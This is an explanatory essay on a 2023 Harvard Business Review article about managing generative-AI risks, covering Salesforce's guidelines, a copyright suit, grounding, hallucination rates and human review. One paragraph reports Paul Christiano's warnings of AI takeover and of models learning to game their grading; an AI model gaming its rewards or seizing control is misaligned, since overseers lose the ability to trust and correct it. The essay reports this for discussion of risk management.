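# Kathy Baxter and Yoav Schlesinger on managing the risks of generative AI

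## The article, its origins and its readers

"Managing the Risks of Generative AI" is an article of advice for companies by Kathy Baxter and Yoav Schlesinger. Generative AI produces new text, images, code or other content in response to a request. *Harvard Business Review* (HBR), a management magazine, published the article on 6 June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both authors worked on responsible AI at Salesforce, which sells software for sales, marketing and customer service. They based their advice on five guidelines that Salesforce had issued in February 2023: accuracy, safety, honesty, empowerment and sustainability. This account relies on those guidelines, a database abstract of the article and interviews with the authors.

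### The authors

Baxter joined Salesforce in 2015 and by January 2024 was its principal architect of responsible AI and technology. In Fiddler AI's webinar *Managing the Risks of Generative AI with Kathy Baxter*, she said she acted as a bridge, coordinating the product managers, engineers, researchers, lawyers, privacy staff and government-affairs staff who each handled part of the company's oversight of AI. She came to the job from user research, which she had done at Google, eBay and Oracle. She later became a vice president, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kathy Baxter* profile. She was also a visiting fellow at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Greenberg (2023), in *Salesforce offers 5 guidelines to reduce AI bias*, reported that she gave feedback on the framework and attended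 two of NIST's three workshops on it.

Schlesinger was an architect in the same department, the Office of Ethical and Humane Use. In his Salesforce staff profile, *Yoav Schlesinger*, he describes evaluating and reducing risks, testing products, and red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. Before that he was a founding member of a technology-and-society lab at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, where he helped develop EthicalOS, a toolkit to help product managers reduce the risks of their products. According to Salesforce, the office helps teams across the company identify risks and set up safeguards, and now also works from separate principles for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps and can act through other software.

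### The five guidelines

Salesforce began writing principles for AI in 2018, before most companies had any use for a text generator. Salesforce spent a year consulting staff, from engineers to lawyers and marketers, and ended with five commitments: its AI would be responsible, accountable, transparent, empowering and inclusive. On 7 February 2023 Paula Goldman, the company's chief ethical and humane use officer, and Baxter added guidance for generative AI in particular. Goldman and Baxter (2023), in *Generative AI*, called it "very much a work in progress" and set out five guidelines:

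- Accuracy: companies should deliver results that people can verify, and should let customers train models on their own data. They should admit uncertainty and help users check an answer, for instance by citing sources or by marking statistics and dates for a second look.
- Safety: companies should test for bias, toxic output and fragility, carry out red teaming, and protect personal information in training data. They should also build in barriers, such as sending AI-written code to an isolated test area before it can reach a live system.
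- Honesty: companies should respect data provenance, the record of where data came from and whether they had permission to use it. When AI delivers content with no person involved, as a chatbot does, they should tell the recipient.
- Empowerment: some processes suit full automation, while in others AI should support a person or leave the judgment to one. Companies need to find the balance, an idea Salesforce later developed under the phrase "human at the helm".
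- Sustainability: companies should develop "right-sized" models where they can, to reduce their carbon footprint, because a smaller, better-trained model sometimes outperforms a larger one.

Much of this carries over from the earlier principles. Empowerment keeps its name. Transparency, which in the older list meant explaining why a system had made a recommendation, is now split between accuracy, which covers the explanation, and honesty, which covers disclosing that a machine wrote the text. Inclusion remains mainly as testing for bias. Sustainability is new to the list, though Salesforce already counted it among its corporate values.

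The five new guidelines have no heading for accountability and contain no equivalent of the 2018 duty to answer to customers and society and seek independent feedback. Baxter nonetheless treated accountability as a serious matter in the webinar, where she described a "responsibility gap" in which dozens or hundreds of people each handle part of an AI system, so nobody in particular is to blame when it fails. She cited a proposal by Missy Cummings, a former fighter pilot who has advised the US Department of Transportation, that AI systems with safety implications should have a chief test pilot, one person who makes the final test and signs for the result.

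### What IT leaders told Salesforce

A Salesforce survey of 515 senior IT leaders, the people who would have to apply such advice, followed the guidelines a month later. SiliconANGLE (2023) covered the results on 6 March. The survey found that 67% of the leaders were prioritizing generative AI for their business within the next 18 months, and a third called it a top priority. Yet 65% could not justify implementing it at the moment. If everyone answered both questions, at least 32% were prioritizing a technology they could not yet justify implementing.

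Their doubts matched the guidelines fairly closely. In the same survey, 59% thought generative AI gave inaccurate outputs, 63% thought the outputs were biased, and 71% expected the technology to increase their carbon footprint. But only 30% thought they needed ethical use guidelines to implement it successfully. My TechDecisions reported that 55% named accurate, complete and unified data as a need, and 54% named stronger security. Salesforce took the 30% to mean that leaders were unsure how to put ethics into practice, but it could equally mean that most of them did not think the lack of a written code was holding them back. Although 83% agreed that businesses must work together to ensure ethical use, that is easy to agree with, and the 30% is probably a better guide to what companies intended to do.

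Two more figures, 79% for worries about security risks and 73% for worries about bias, probably describe everyone surveyed, though confirming this would require the questionnaire. Salesforce's announcement gave them in a sentence about the 33% of respondents who called generative AI "over-hyped", then noted that concerns "extend beyond" that group. Read literally, the percentages describe only the sceptics, in which case the 79% would be about 134 people rather than about 407. But Salesforce's *Stat Library*, a collection of figures that the company offers for republication, gives both percentages for "IT leaders" without restriction, and Futurum Group's *IT Leaders Prioritize Generative AI as a Game-Changer, But Concerns Abound* also applies them to everyone surveyed. CFO Dive reported that seven in ten executives saw new security risks to company data, which is at least compatible with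 a high figure for the full sample.

### What counts as a risk

"Risk" in this advice means harm from the business use of AI. Baxter's examples in the webinar were wrong answers, biased or toxic output, security failures, the carbon and water that models use, and people losing their jobs to automation. Her host, Joshua Rubin of Fiddler AI, a company that makes tools for monitoring AI, added damage to a firm's reputation and revenue lost when the world changes and a model's predictions become outdated. Baxter thought these risks already existed with predictive AI, which produces scores or forecasts rather than text, and that generative AI amplified them. She found errors especially worrying when the customer is another business, because enterprises demand accuracy from what they buy.

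*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) describes a "widening divide" between people who emphasize existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and people who concentrate on harms that are already happening. Baxter explicitly took the second position. She told the webinar audience that she did not believe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people across most intellectual work, was coming to kill us. "We know how to do AI safely," she said. She thought the discipline to do it was missing, as were buyers and consumers willing to refuse products whose makers would not explain where their data came from.

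That is a stronger claim than the rest of her talk supports. She had said earlier that regulators can set a limit for a heavy metal in food, but nobody knows how much bias or toxicity in a model is too much. She also said there was "no solid right answer" on how to evaluate a model or test it for data leaks. The statements are consistent only if "safely" refers to a way of working. She admired the NIST framework because it describes a process, from concept to launch and afterwards, rather than sorting outcomes into good and bad. She said a good process can still end in harm but makes it much less likely.

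Paul Christiano, a researcher on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), thinks the danger is far more serious. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened his lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone, even a president, could do no more to stop them than a private citizen could do to stop the US military. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes his worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

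Baxter and Christiano disagree about what is lacking. Baxter thinks it is the will to apply known methods. If Christiano is right, the methods themselves are inadequate, and a company could follow all five guidelines and still depend on a model whose developers do not know what goals it has learned to pursue. Almost three years of rapid progress separate the two statements, and Christiano was talking about far more capable systems than the ones Baxter was dealing with. The practical advice is still useful within its limits, because a retailer that checks its chatbot's answers will mislead fewer customers whether or not Christiano's forecast comes true. The assurance that safety in general is a solved problem, requiring only good behaviour, is harder to defend.

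### Reception

HBR's own reprints kept the article in circulation longest. In January 2024 its book arm included the article as the tenth of eleven chapters in Harvard Business Review's *Generative AI* (2024), a collection for managers. The magazine ran it again in October 2024 under a shortened title, *Managing the Risks of Gen AI* (Baxter and Schlesinger, 2024). The library record lists this version as four pages in a special issue for that fall. Its database abstract still has 67% of senior IT leaders prioritizing AI "within the next 18 months", although that period, counted from the March 2023 survey, had ended in September 2024.

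Republication is good evidence that the publisher expected demand, but there is little record of what readers did with the advice. An information-ethics blog linked to the article in July 2023, in a post also called *Managing the Risks of Generative AI* (2023). The blogger copied HBR's two-sentence summary of a new set of guidelines with "five focus areas" and added no opinion, and nobody left a comment. Fiddler AI's webinar of 18 January 2024, advertised as *AI Explained* (2024), shared the article's title, but its guest was Baxter, so it hardly counts as an outside response. When a listener asked which ethical framework a company new to generative AI should follow, she posted links to the February guidelines and to her model of how a company's AI ethics practice matures. No scholarly citation of the article, no course that assigns it and no published criticism of it has come to light. *The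 AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue that combines many earlier lists of AI risks, does cite Baxter's research, but it draws on a separate 2022 paper about machine learning risks that she wrote with two co-authors before the HBR article.

The guidelines attracted more press than the article did. Two weeks after they appeared, Greenberg, in the technology site TechRepublic, repeated Salesforce's description of them as the industry's first for trusted generative AI. He framed them as a remedy for bias, which is only one item under one of the five headings, and gave much of his space to five kinds of bias that Baxter took from a 2021 paper by Harini Suresh and John Guttag of MIT. In one of her examples, a lending model trained on an accurate record of discrimination against Black borrowers will learn to refuse Black applicants. Greenberg also credited "the MIT authors" with the sentence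 about larger models not always being better, which Goldman and Baxter wrote. My TechDecisions, a trade publication, printed the five guidelines next to the survey results. Neither outlet asked whether companies that followed the guidelines had fewer failures than those that did not.

Salesforce staff have continued to address the same audience. Schlesinger discussed the subject on a business podcast, in the Rehumanize Institute's episode *Building Trust into Generative AI*. In September 2026, Paula Goldman published *Manage the Machine*, a book for business leaders on which tasks to delegate to AI and where people should take the lead.

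### The seller's interest

Salesforce sells products that would help a manager follow much of this advice. Goldman and Baxter recommend that customers train models on their own data, and Salesforce's business is holding customer data. When they introduced the guidelines, they reported that the company's Einstein products were making nearly 200 billion predictions a day. The survey announcement quoted a Salesforce executive, Clara Shih, who recommended "trusted data and human-in-the-loop workflows", in which a person reviews or approves the system's output before it takes effect. In the webinar, Baxter described Salesforce's "trust layer", software that masks personal information in a user's request before it reaches the model and screens both the request and the reply for toxic language.

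Baxter argued that responsible AI should not be a "market differentiator", because everyone should want the products they use to be safe, whoever makes them, and companies that publish their methods and findings help one another improve. She advised buyers to check a vendor's claims by asking for a model card, which describes a model's training data, tests, known biases and intended uses, and to go back for better answers before buying. This advice applies to Salesforce as much as to its rivals, which counts in her favour. But she also argued that consumers can reward responsible companies with their money, and that giving users control over their data brings a better return on investment. If so, responsibility is a market differentiator, even if it should not be.

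The advice may still be sound, and some of it runs against a seller's interest in speed, such as the insistence on consent for training data and on human review before AI-written code goes live. Baxter told Greenberg that the NIST framework contains the same concepts, but her own role weakens this support. She contributed to the framework and admitted in the webinar that she was biased in its favour.

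The commercial interest shows more in what the guidelines leave out. In explaining its older principles, Salesforce wrote that it asks of any AI feature "not only can we do something but also should we do it". The five guidelines cover how corporate buyers should adopt generative AI, but not whether they should. The closest they come to advising against adoption is the remark that some cases require human judgment. Whether to adopt the technology was still an open question for the 65% of IT leaders who could not yet justify using it.

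## Choosing data and checking accuracy

The first task is to establish where the data came from. For data a company collects itself, this mostly means recording what each customer provided, when, and for what purpose. It is harder when the company buys a model, because the supplier chose the training data, and most of it came from people who never dealt with either business. A lawsuit over Salesforce's own models gives a good idea of how much a buyer can find out.

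### The authors' suit against Salesforce

Two novelists, E. Molly Tanzer and Jennifer Gilmore, sued Salesforce for copyright infringement in a San Francisco federal court on 15 October 2025. Their complaint, Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), concerns Books3, a set of about 196,640 books that a developer assembled from the pirate website Bibliotik. Two larger datasets contained copies of Books3 until October 2023: The Pile, which the research group EleutherAI introduced in 2020, and RedPajama, from the company Together AI, where Books3 was named "RedPajama-Books".

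Most of the evidence in the complaint comes from Salesforce itself. The company's paper on its CodeGen models, which it released in March 2022, reported that every version was first trained on The Pile. In June 2023, the month HBR published Baxter and Schlesinger's article, Salesforce released its XGen models with a chart that listed RedPajama-Books among the training data. A GitHub user asked for the data, and a Salesforce employee replied the next day with links to RedPajama and to EleutherAI's website. According to the complaint, Salesforce replaced the chart around September 2023 with one that listed only "natural language data". A technical report that month described "a mixture of publicly available data", and in December a company blog called the dataset "legally compliant". The complaint has weaker evidence about later models, including one that Salesforce built into its Agentforce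 product. It alleges "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they do not yet have direct evidence, that these models used the same books.

Salesforce would not comment when the authors sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Authors Claim Salesforce Used Pirated Books to Train AI Models* (2025). In March 2026, both sides filed a *Joint Case Management Statement and Rule 26(f) Report* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Salesforce denies infringement and says its use of the books, "if any", was fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It also denies that the authors suffered any harm and wants them to prove that their books were in the datasets. The authors have quoted the company's chief executive, Marc Benioff, who criticized other AI companies for using "stolen" training data and said that paying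 the people who made it would be "very easy to do", according to Claims Journal's *Salesforce Sued By Authors Over Artificial Intelligence Software* (2025).

A decision is a long way off. The court has combined the case with a second suit, so five named authors now hope to represent a class they estimate in the hundreds of thousands. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Breyer adopts Plaintiffs' schedule in Salesforce Copyright Litigation* (2026) reported that Judge Charles Breyer adopted the authors' timetable. Both sides will finish their written arguments in March 2028 on the class and on whether the judge can decide the case without a trial. Breyer left the trial date open.

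One of the authors' legal arguments concerns the provenance of the books. They cite a 2025 ruling by another judge in the same district, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which treated pirating books to build a library as a separate use from training, and "not a transformative one". Anthropic later settled with a group of authors for $1.5 billion. If Breyer follows the ruling's reasoning, Salesforce could lose over how it obtained the books even if training on them was lawful.

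A careful buyer with some specialist knowledge could have worked out most of this in July 2023. The chart listed RedPajama-Books, and EleutherAI had described Books3 as derived from Bibliotik in its paper on The Pile. By October the same buyer would have found only "natural language data". "Publicly available" means that anyone can download the text, whether or not they have permission to use it, and "legally compliant" is a conclusion the buyer can't check. Baxter's advice to ask for a model card before buying is sensible, but the supplier decides what goes in the card. In a 2023 account of how it applied the five guidelines, Salesforce reported having model cards for its predictive AI but mentioned none for its generative models.

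Unlike a customer, the authors can demand internal documents, and in March 2026 the court approved terms for inspecting source code. A related case suggests that this access can make a large difference. Breyer at first dismissed a similar suit against the software company Databricks, then let it proceed in April 2026 after the authors added evidence obtained through the court's disclosure process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). That case also concerns Books3 and is well ahead of the one against Salesforce. On 18 December 2026, Breyer will consider whether to decide it without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

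The suit also gives suppliers a reason to publish less, since the chart that made XGen unusually easy to check is now evidence against the company that published it. A buyer's best protection is probably a contract in which the supplier states its sources and agrees to pay if a copyright owner sues, though the buyer still would not know what data went into the model.

### Three kinds of customer data

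Companies have far more control over data about their own customers. In Fiddler AI's webinar, Baxter recommended labelling this data by how the company got it, and ranked three kinds.

Zero-party data is data that customers deliberately give a company. Baxter tells her favourite coffee shop her birthday to get a free cup of coffee, and a customer of a makeup site might fill in a form about skin tone and preferences. First-party data comes from the company's own dealings with the customer, such as searches, clicks and purchases. Third-party data is bought from outsiders such as data brokers, and Baxter also includes a company's inferences about a customer in this category. She ranks third-party data last because it is less reliable and because the customer probably never agreed to the inference or the sale.

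Baxter gives the example of someone who buys something for a coworker who has just had a baby, and then keeps getting recommendations for baby products from the shop. The purchase record is correct, but the shop has wrongly concluded that the buyer has a baby. Under Baxter's definitions, that conclusion is third-party data, even though the shop drew it from its own sales records. A company can therefore refuse to deal with brokers and still fill its database with third-party data, the least reliable kind. Baxter suggests that companies tell customers why they are seeing a recommendation (for instance, "based on past purchases") and let them delete the purchase that led to it. She expects this to make the system more accurate and more trusted.

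The data customers volunteer is less reliable than she suggests when she ranks it highest and says, "You can trust that." A person who wants free coffee can give any birthday, and someone's skin-care preferences at 25 may be useless at 40. A customer who gives a birthday in exchange for a drink also has not agreed to let the shop train a model on it. Salesforce warns customers who build their own models that an ordinary field such as a zip code can correlate with race. A company may collect the zip code honestly, with consent, and still produce a biased model.

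Some data also cannot come from a company's own customers. Baxter noted that a filter for offensive Spanish needs examples from Spain, Argentina and Mexico as well as from Spanish speakers in the United States, because what counts as an insult varies by region. A company new to those markets would have to get the examples elsewhere. Her ranking works well for facts about individual customers, and she probably never meant it as a rule for all data.

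### Training a model and grounding one

The February guidelines recommended training, but when Salesforce described its own practice later in 2023, it emphasized grounding, which means giving a model chosen documents or records to base its answer on. People often confuse training with grounding, but they have quite different consequences for the company that owns the data.

The complaint that book authors filed against Salesforce contains a usable description of training, apart from its legal claims about what the model takes from each book. Developers collect and clean a large body of text and feed it to the model, which gradually adjusts its output to come closer to that text. The result is a large set of numbers, called weights. Few companies train a model from scratch. They usually fine-tune a finished one, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of their own examples.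 The finished weights contain no index of documents, so the model cannot reliably identify which document a sentence came from.

Grounding leaves the weights alone and changes what the model receives with each question. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG):

1. The company chooses its documents, such as repair articles, divides them into passages and builds a searchable index.
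2. A customer asks a question, and software searches the index for the passages that seem most relevant.
3. The software sends the question and the passages to the model together, with an instruction to answer from them.
4. The model writes an answer, to which the software can attach links to the passages.

The main costs of training come at the start, when the company prepares examples, pays for computing and tests the new version. It has to repeat this work whenever the facts change. Grounding is easier to start and update, because answers can use a corrected article as soon as it is in the index. But the company pays for the search and the extra text on every request, and somebody has to keep the articles correct.

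A model that learned last year's returns policy in training may go on stating it after the policy changes. If the customer in Baxter's example wants the baby purchase removed, a company with a grounded system can delete the record, but a company that trained its model on the purchase may have to train it again, because the model contains no separate record to delete. These are good reasons to prefer grounding for facts. Training is better suited to stable habits, such as a company's tone of voice.

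Grounding fails when the right article is missing or out of date, when the search finds the manual for a different router, or when the model fills a gap with something it learned in training. Salesforce described its version, "dynamic grounding", as restricting the model to factual, up-to-date data, and said that answers based on a customer's own knowledge articles "are accurate and come from a trusted source". It is reasonable to call the source trusted, but the answers may not be accurate, because a model can be given a correct article and still generate something false.

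### What counts as an accurate answer

To find out how often that happens, a company has to decide what counts as a correct answer, which depends heavily on the task. Baxter gave the example of a customer asking how to fix a router. There is a specific set of steps, so the company can compare the answer with the knowledge article that lists them. But when a marketer asks for an email subject line, she said, dozens could be right. Some will be closer to the company's voice, and others will be better at making readers afraid of missing out.

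Under the February guidelines, companies should balance accuracy, precision and recall. These measures come from classification, in which a system sorts things into categories. Suppose a system sorts 1,000 customer messages, of which 80 are urgent. It flags 50 as urgent, 40 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are urgent: 40 out of 50, or 80%.
- Recall is the share of urgent messages that the system flags: 40 out of 80, or 50%.
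- Accuracy is the share of all messages that it sorts correctly: 40 urgent ones and 910 others, or 95%.

The system's 95% accuracy is only three points higher than the 92% that a system would score if it never flagged anything. Its main weakness is recall, because it misses half the urgent messages. Flagging all 1,000 messages would raise recall to 100% but cut precision to 8%. The right balance depends on which error does more harm. A hospital would accept many false alarms to avoid missing one emergency, but a shop probably would not.

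These measures work because each message is either urgent or not, and a person can label a sample in advance. To apply them to free text, someone first has to break it into separate claims. If the router article has eight steps, and the answer gives six of them plus one that the model invented, the answer's precision is six out of seven (86%) and its recall is six out of eight (75%). Neither number would change if the steps were in the wrong order. The subject line has no list of correct answers to count against, so Baxter suggested choosing perhaps three candidates and trying them on customers. This is a fair test of which line works best, but a misleading line might well win.

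### How often grounded systems hallucinate

The best evidence on grounding comes from law, where a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, can end up in a court filing. Among legal publishers, Casetext had written of "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and their colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first preregistered test of such tools, recording their plan before they collected results. They compared three legal tools that use retrieval, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, with GPT-4, a general-purpose model. The legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, so grounding did help, but each still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

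Those products are now more than two years old. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (August 2026) compared eight grounded systems on two sets of legal material, one of them about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The most reliable system combined GPT-5 with BM25, a long-established search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The worst systems, which used the small model Llama3-8B, hallucinated in nearly half of their answers. A second set of questions, written by legal experts, showed the same pattern. Reliability evidently depends on more than grounding, and the choice of model matters a great deal. Stronger models than GPT-5 are now on sale, so the study does not show the best a company can achieve today.

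It also found that most hallucinations were single unsupported claims in answers that were otherwise sound. Such high rates are still possible because an answer can contain many claims. If each answer contains ten claims, and each claim has an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, about 40% of answers will contain at least one unsupported claim. The supplier of such a system could truthfully advertise that 95% of its claims are supported, so anyone comparing products needs to know whether a rate refers to claims or to whole answers.

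A test on the Japanese bar exam also supports supplying models with documents. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that the models mentioned. The models got 14.8% of their references to laws wrong and 66.9% of their references to precedents. Giving OpenAI's o3 model some worked examples reduced its error rate only slightly, from 34.7% to 30.8%. Every model had its lowest error rate in a condition labelled "FS+Law", which appears to have added the text of the law to the examples. A company might reasonably conclude that supplying documents helps most where a model's recall is poorest, which would include nearly everything about the company's own products.

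It is unclear how far these figures apply outside law, because legal questions are difficult and the documents are long. A support desk with forty well-maintained articles may do much better, but it would have to measure its own error rate to know.

### Showing sources and uncertainty

Some errors will remain, so the last part of the advice is to give readers ways to find them, which Baxter called "signals of veracity". Her main example was a link to the knowledge article behind an answer. This is very useful for the router, because the customer or a support agent can open the article and compare the steps. But a link shows only which document the system retrieved, and the reader still has to check whether the document supports the answer. If the typical error is one bad claim in a sound answer, a single link at the bottom leaves the reader to check every sentence. A link beside each claim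 would make checking much faster.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats hallucinations as inherent in the technology and focuses on showing unsupported claims and omissions to the person who checks the summary. Omissions deserve this attention because links and citations in a summary can't direct a reader to facts it leaves out.

Warnings about uncertainty are harder to get right. The February guidelines suggest marking doubtful items for a second look. A company can measure the precision and recall of a tool that does this by taking a sample of answers, finding the unsupported claims by hand, and counting how many the tool marked and how many of its marks were false alarms. Salesforce also uses general disclaimers, such as pop-ups explaining that generative AI is still evolving. A disclaimer on every answer has perfect recall but very low precision,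 and it gives a customer with the wrong router instructions no more reason to check them than a customer with the right ones.

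## Human review and testing

Linked sources and notes about uncertainty help only if somebody checks them. A company can let customers check some outputs themselves, but an employee should approve others first, which is known as having a human in the loop. The company then needs to know how many errors that employee will miss.

### Choosing what a person must approve

The most useful test for whether a person should review an AI's output is how much harm an error would do and whether the company could undo it. A dull subject line loses a few clicks, and a shop can reverse a mistaken refund, but a customer who acts on wrong medical advice may be hurt before anyone notices. Sometimes a rule decides whether a person must be involved. The GDPR restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone. According to Salesforce's *Trust in the Era of Agents*, the company bars customers from using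 its AI to give people individual medical, legal or financial advice unless a qualified professional approves it.

Salesforce's *Building Trust in AI Needs a Human Touch* lists situations that call for more human involvement, including high stakes, unknown data sources, persuasive writing and any output for external use. The company's researchers collected more than 1,000 uses of generative AI at its Dreamforce conference and talked at length with 30 buyers, administrators and users. Of 90 uses collected in one session, only two suited full autonomy.

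These are sensible questions, but a company that applied them literally would review almost everything. An email confirming a delivery and an email offering to settle a lawsuit are both for external use. The same customers warned that they might abandon a system that stopped saving them time, so a company has to rank its outputs and accept that some will go out without human review.

### The rubber stamp

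Baxter worried most about reviewers who can't judge what they approve. Laws may require a person to make the final decision on whom to hire, she said in Fiddler AI's webinar, but "it doesn't mean anything if you don't empower the human to know" whether the decision is accurate and fair. Otherwise the person is "just a rubber stamp", and the company obeys the letter of the law but not its spirit.

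Someone checking a draft about a broken router needs to see the draft, with doubtful claims marked, beside the customer's question and the relevant passage of the repair article. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the EU AI Act's rules on oversight into questions about hiring software, also asks whether reviewers see several possible outputs instead of one, are trained to interpret explanations, and can change a result in ordinary cases as well as exceptional ones. Reviewers also need time. If a manager expects sixty approvals an hour and complains about rejections, reviewers will soon learn to approve drafts by default.

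Salesforce uses the phrase "human at the helm" for two different ways to keep people from approving AI output without checking it. One is to make each review better. Salesforce gives its "send" and "edit" buttons the same colour, so that users are less likely to send an email unread, and its email tools require a confirmation step. It calls such deliberate pauses "mindful friction".

The other remedy is to review less. Salesforce's *How we’re combining human and machine intelligence for the AI era* concedes that checking every output is sometimes unrealistic, and proposes system-wide controls so that people can focus on the items that most need judgment. That may be the right choice, but a company should understand that it leaves most outputs unreviewed.

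### Full review and selective review

Suppose a company's AI drafts 10,000 customer emails a week and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. If reviewers read every draft and catch 70% of the errors, 60 still reach customers. At one minute a draft, the review takes about 167 hours a week, or slightly more than four full-time jobs. The work also encourages inattention, because a reviewer who approved every draft without reading it would be right 98% of the time.

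Now suppose that 2,000 of the drafts are high-risk because they concern refunds, contracts or safety, and that these contain half of the errors. The company could review only those drafts and use some of the time it saves to read them more carefully. The last row of the table shows the result if spending three minutes on each draft raises the catch rate to 90%.

| Policy | Hours a week | High-risk errors sent | Other errors sent |
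|---|---|---|---|
| All drafts, one minute each | 167 | 30 | 30 |
| High-risk drafts, one minute each | 33 | 30 | 100 |
| High-risk drafts, three minutes each | 100 | 10 | 100 |

Careful selective review misses 110 errors, compared with 60 for full review, but it catches 20 more high-risk errors and takes 67 fewer hours. It results in less total harm if a high-risk error is more than three and a half times as bad as an ordinary one, which seems likely if the high-risk error is a wrong contract term and the ordinary one is a wrong opening hour.

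All of this depends on sorting the drafts correctly and on the assumed catch rates, and a company can check both without much work. Reading a random sample of 400 of the other 8,000 drafts would take less than seven hours a week and show whether serious errors were ending up in the wrong pile. A manager can measure the catch rate by slipping 50 drafts with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers find.

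### How well people oversee AI

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. Differences in performance are given as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations; 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

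People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One study in the collection shows both patterns. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are weak at a task are also bad at knowing when to overrule the machine. A company should therefore choose reviewers who know the subject better than the model does, or who have facts it lacks, such as what the customer said on the phone.

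Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some entries may be wrong, but two nearly separate sets of studies now show the same pattern.

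The results undermine the assumption that a person and a machine together must be safer than either alone, but neither analysis shows that companies should drop their reviewers. An average score may treat all errors alike, even though a reviewer who stops one disastrous email a year may be worth the salary.

Green (2021) goes further in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 policy documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial risk-assessment tools. He concluded that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift the blame onto low-level operators. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one of his experiments, run with Yiling Chen in 2019,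 in which people judged pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it made the decisions more racially disparate.

Baxter and Green agree that rubber-stamp review is a problem, but they differ over whether giving reviewers more information is enough to fix it. The evidence is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference. In the 2026 one, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, and results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The finding about divided tasks gives some support to selective review, although dividing a task is not quite the same as choosing which drafts to read. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory because studies that used explanations may have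 differed in other ways.

Better information probably helps reviewers, but a company should check that it does. Green would require a government agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. A private company has no equivalent public approval process, but it can still test its reviewers before relying on them.

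His point about blame applies to the example. Reviewers who work normally will miss 60 errors a week, and the manager who set the pace and the error rate should answer for those. Reviewers should answer only for doing their own checks honestly. Each process needs a named owner with the power to slow or stop it, a role close to the chief test pilot that Baxter favours. Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025) describes a practical version of this for the company's products. Salesforce files ethical faults as software bugs, each with an owner, a severity score and a deadline, and an unresolved bug can delay a launch.

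### Testing before and after launch

Testing can find the fault behind errors that reviewers catch one at a time. The advice from Baxter and Salesforce forms a five-step procedure when put in order.

1. List the harms early. Baxter wants a diverse team to ask at the start how people could misuse the product and whom it could hurt. If a company only attacks the product at the end, she said, it puts "Band-Aids" on each fault. When Salesforce reviewed a tool that summarizes student records, it listed stereotypes in advisers' notes as a risk, told the model to avoid assumptions based on demographics, and tested for bias.
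2. Test with varied people and languages. Baxter, who is from the American South, recalled that her accent and grammar stood out when she moved to California, and said she would have had to change how she spoke for a chatbot to understand her. For its customer service agent, Salesforce asked employees around the world to invent detailed customers and play them, looking for bias and cultural blunders.
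3. Test adversarially. People try to provoke harmful output first, because they can invent attacks that software would miss. Software then produces many random variations on the attacks that worked, a method called fuzzing. Testers should also look for ordinary requests that produce bad answers by accident.
4. Monitor after launch. Salesforce's audit trail records what the system did, can alert managers when enough users give a thumbs down, and tracks how often users edit a draft before sending it. A low editing rate is ambiguous, since it could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them. Drafts with planted errors would help to tell the two apart.
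5. Collect reports. Goldman described anonymous channels for employees in Thriving on Overload's *Paula Goldman on trust patterns, intentional orchestration, enhancing human connection* (2025). Customers can flag bad answers inside the product, and outsiders can write to a security address or claim a reward for finding a flaw. Baxter warned that if colleagues see the responsible-AI staff as "ethics police", they will look for ways around them.

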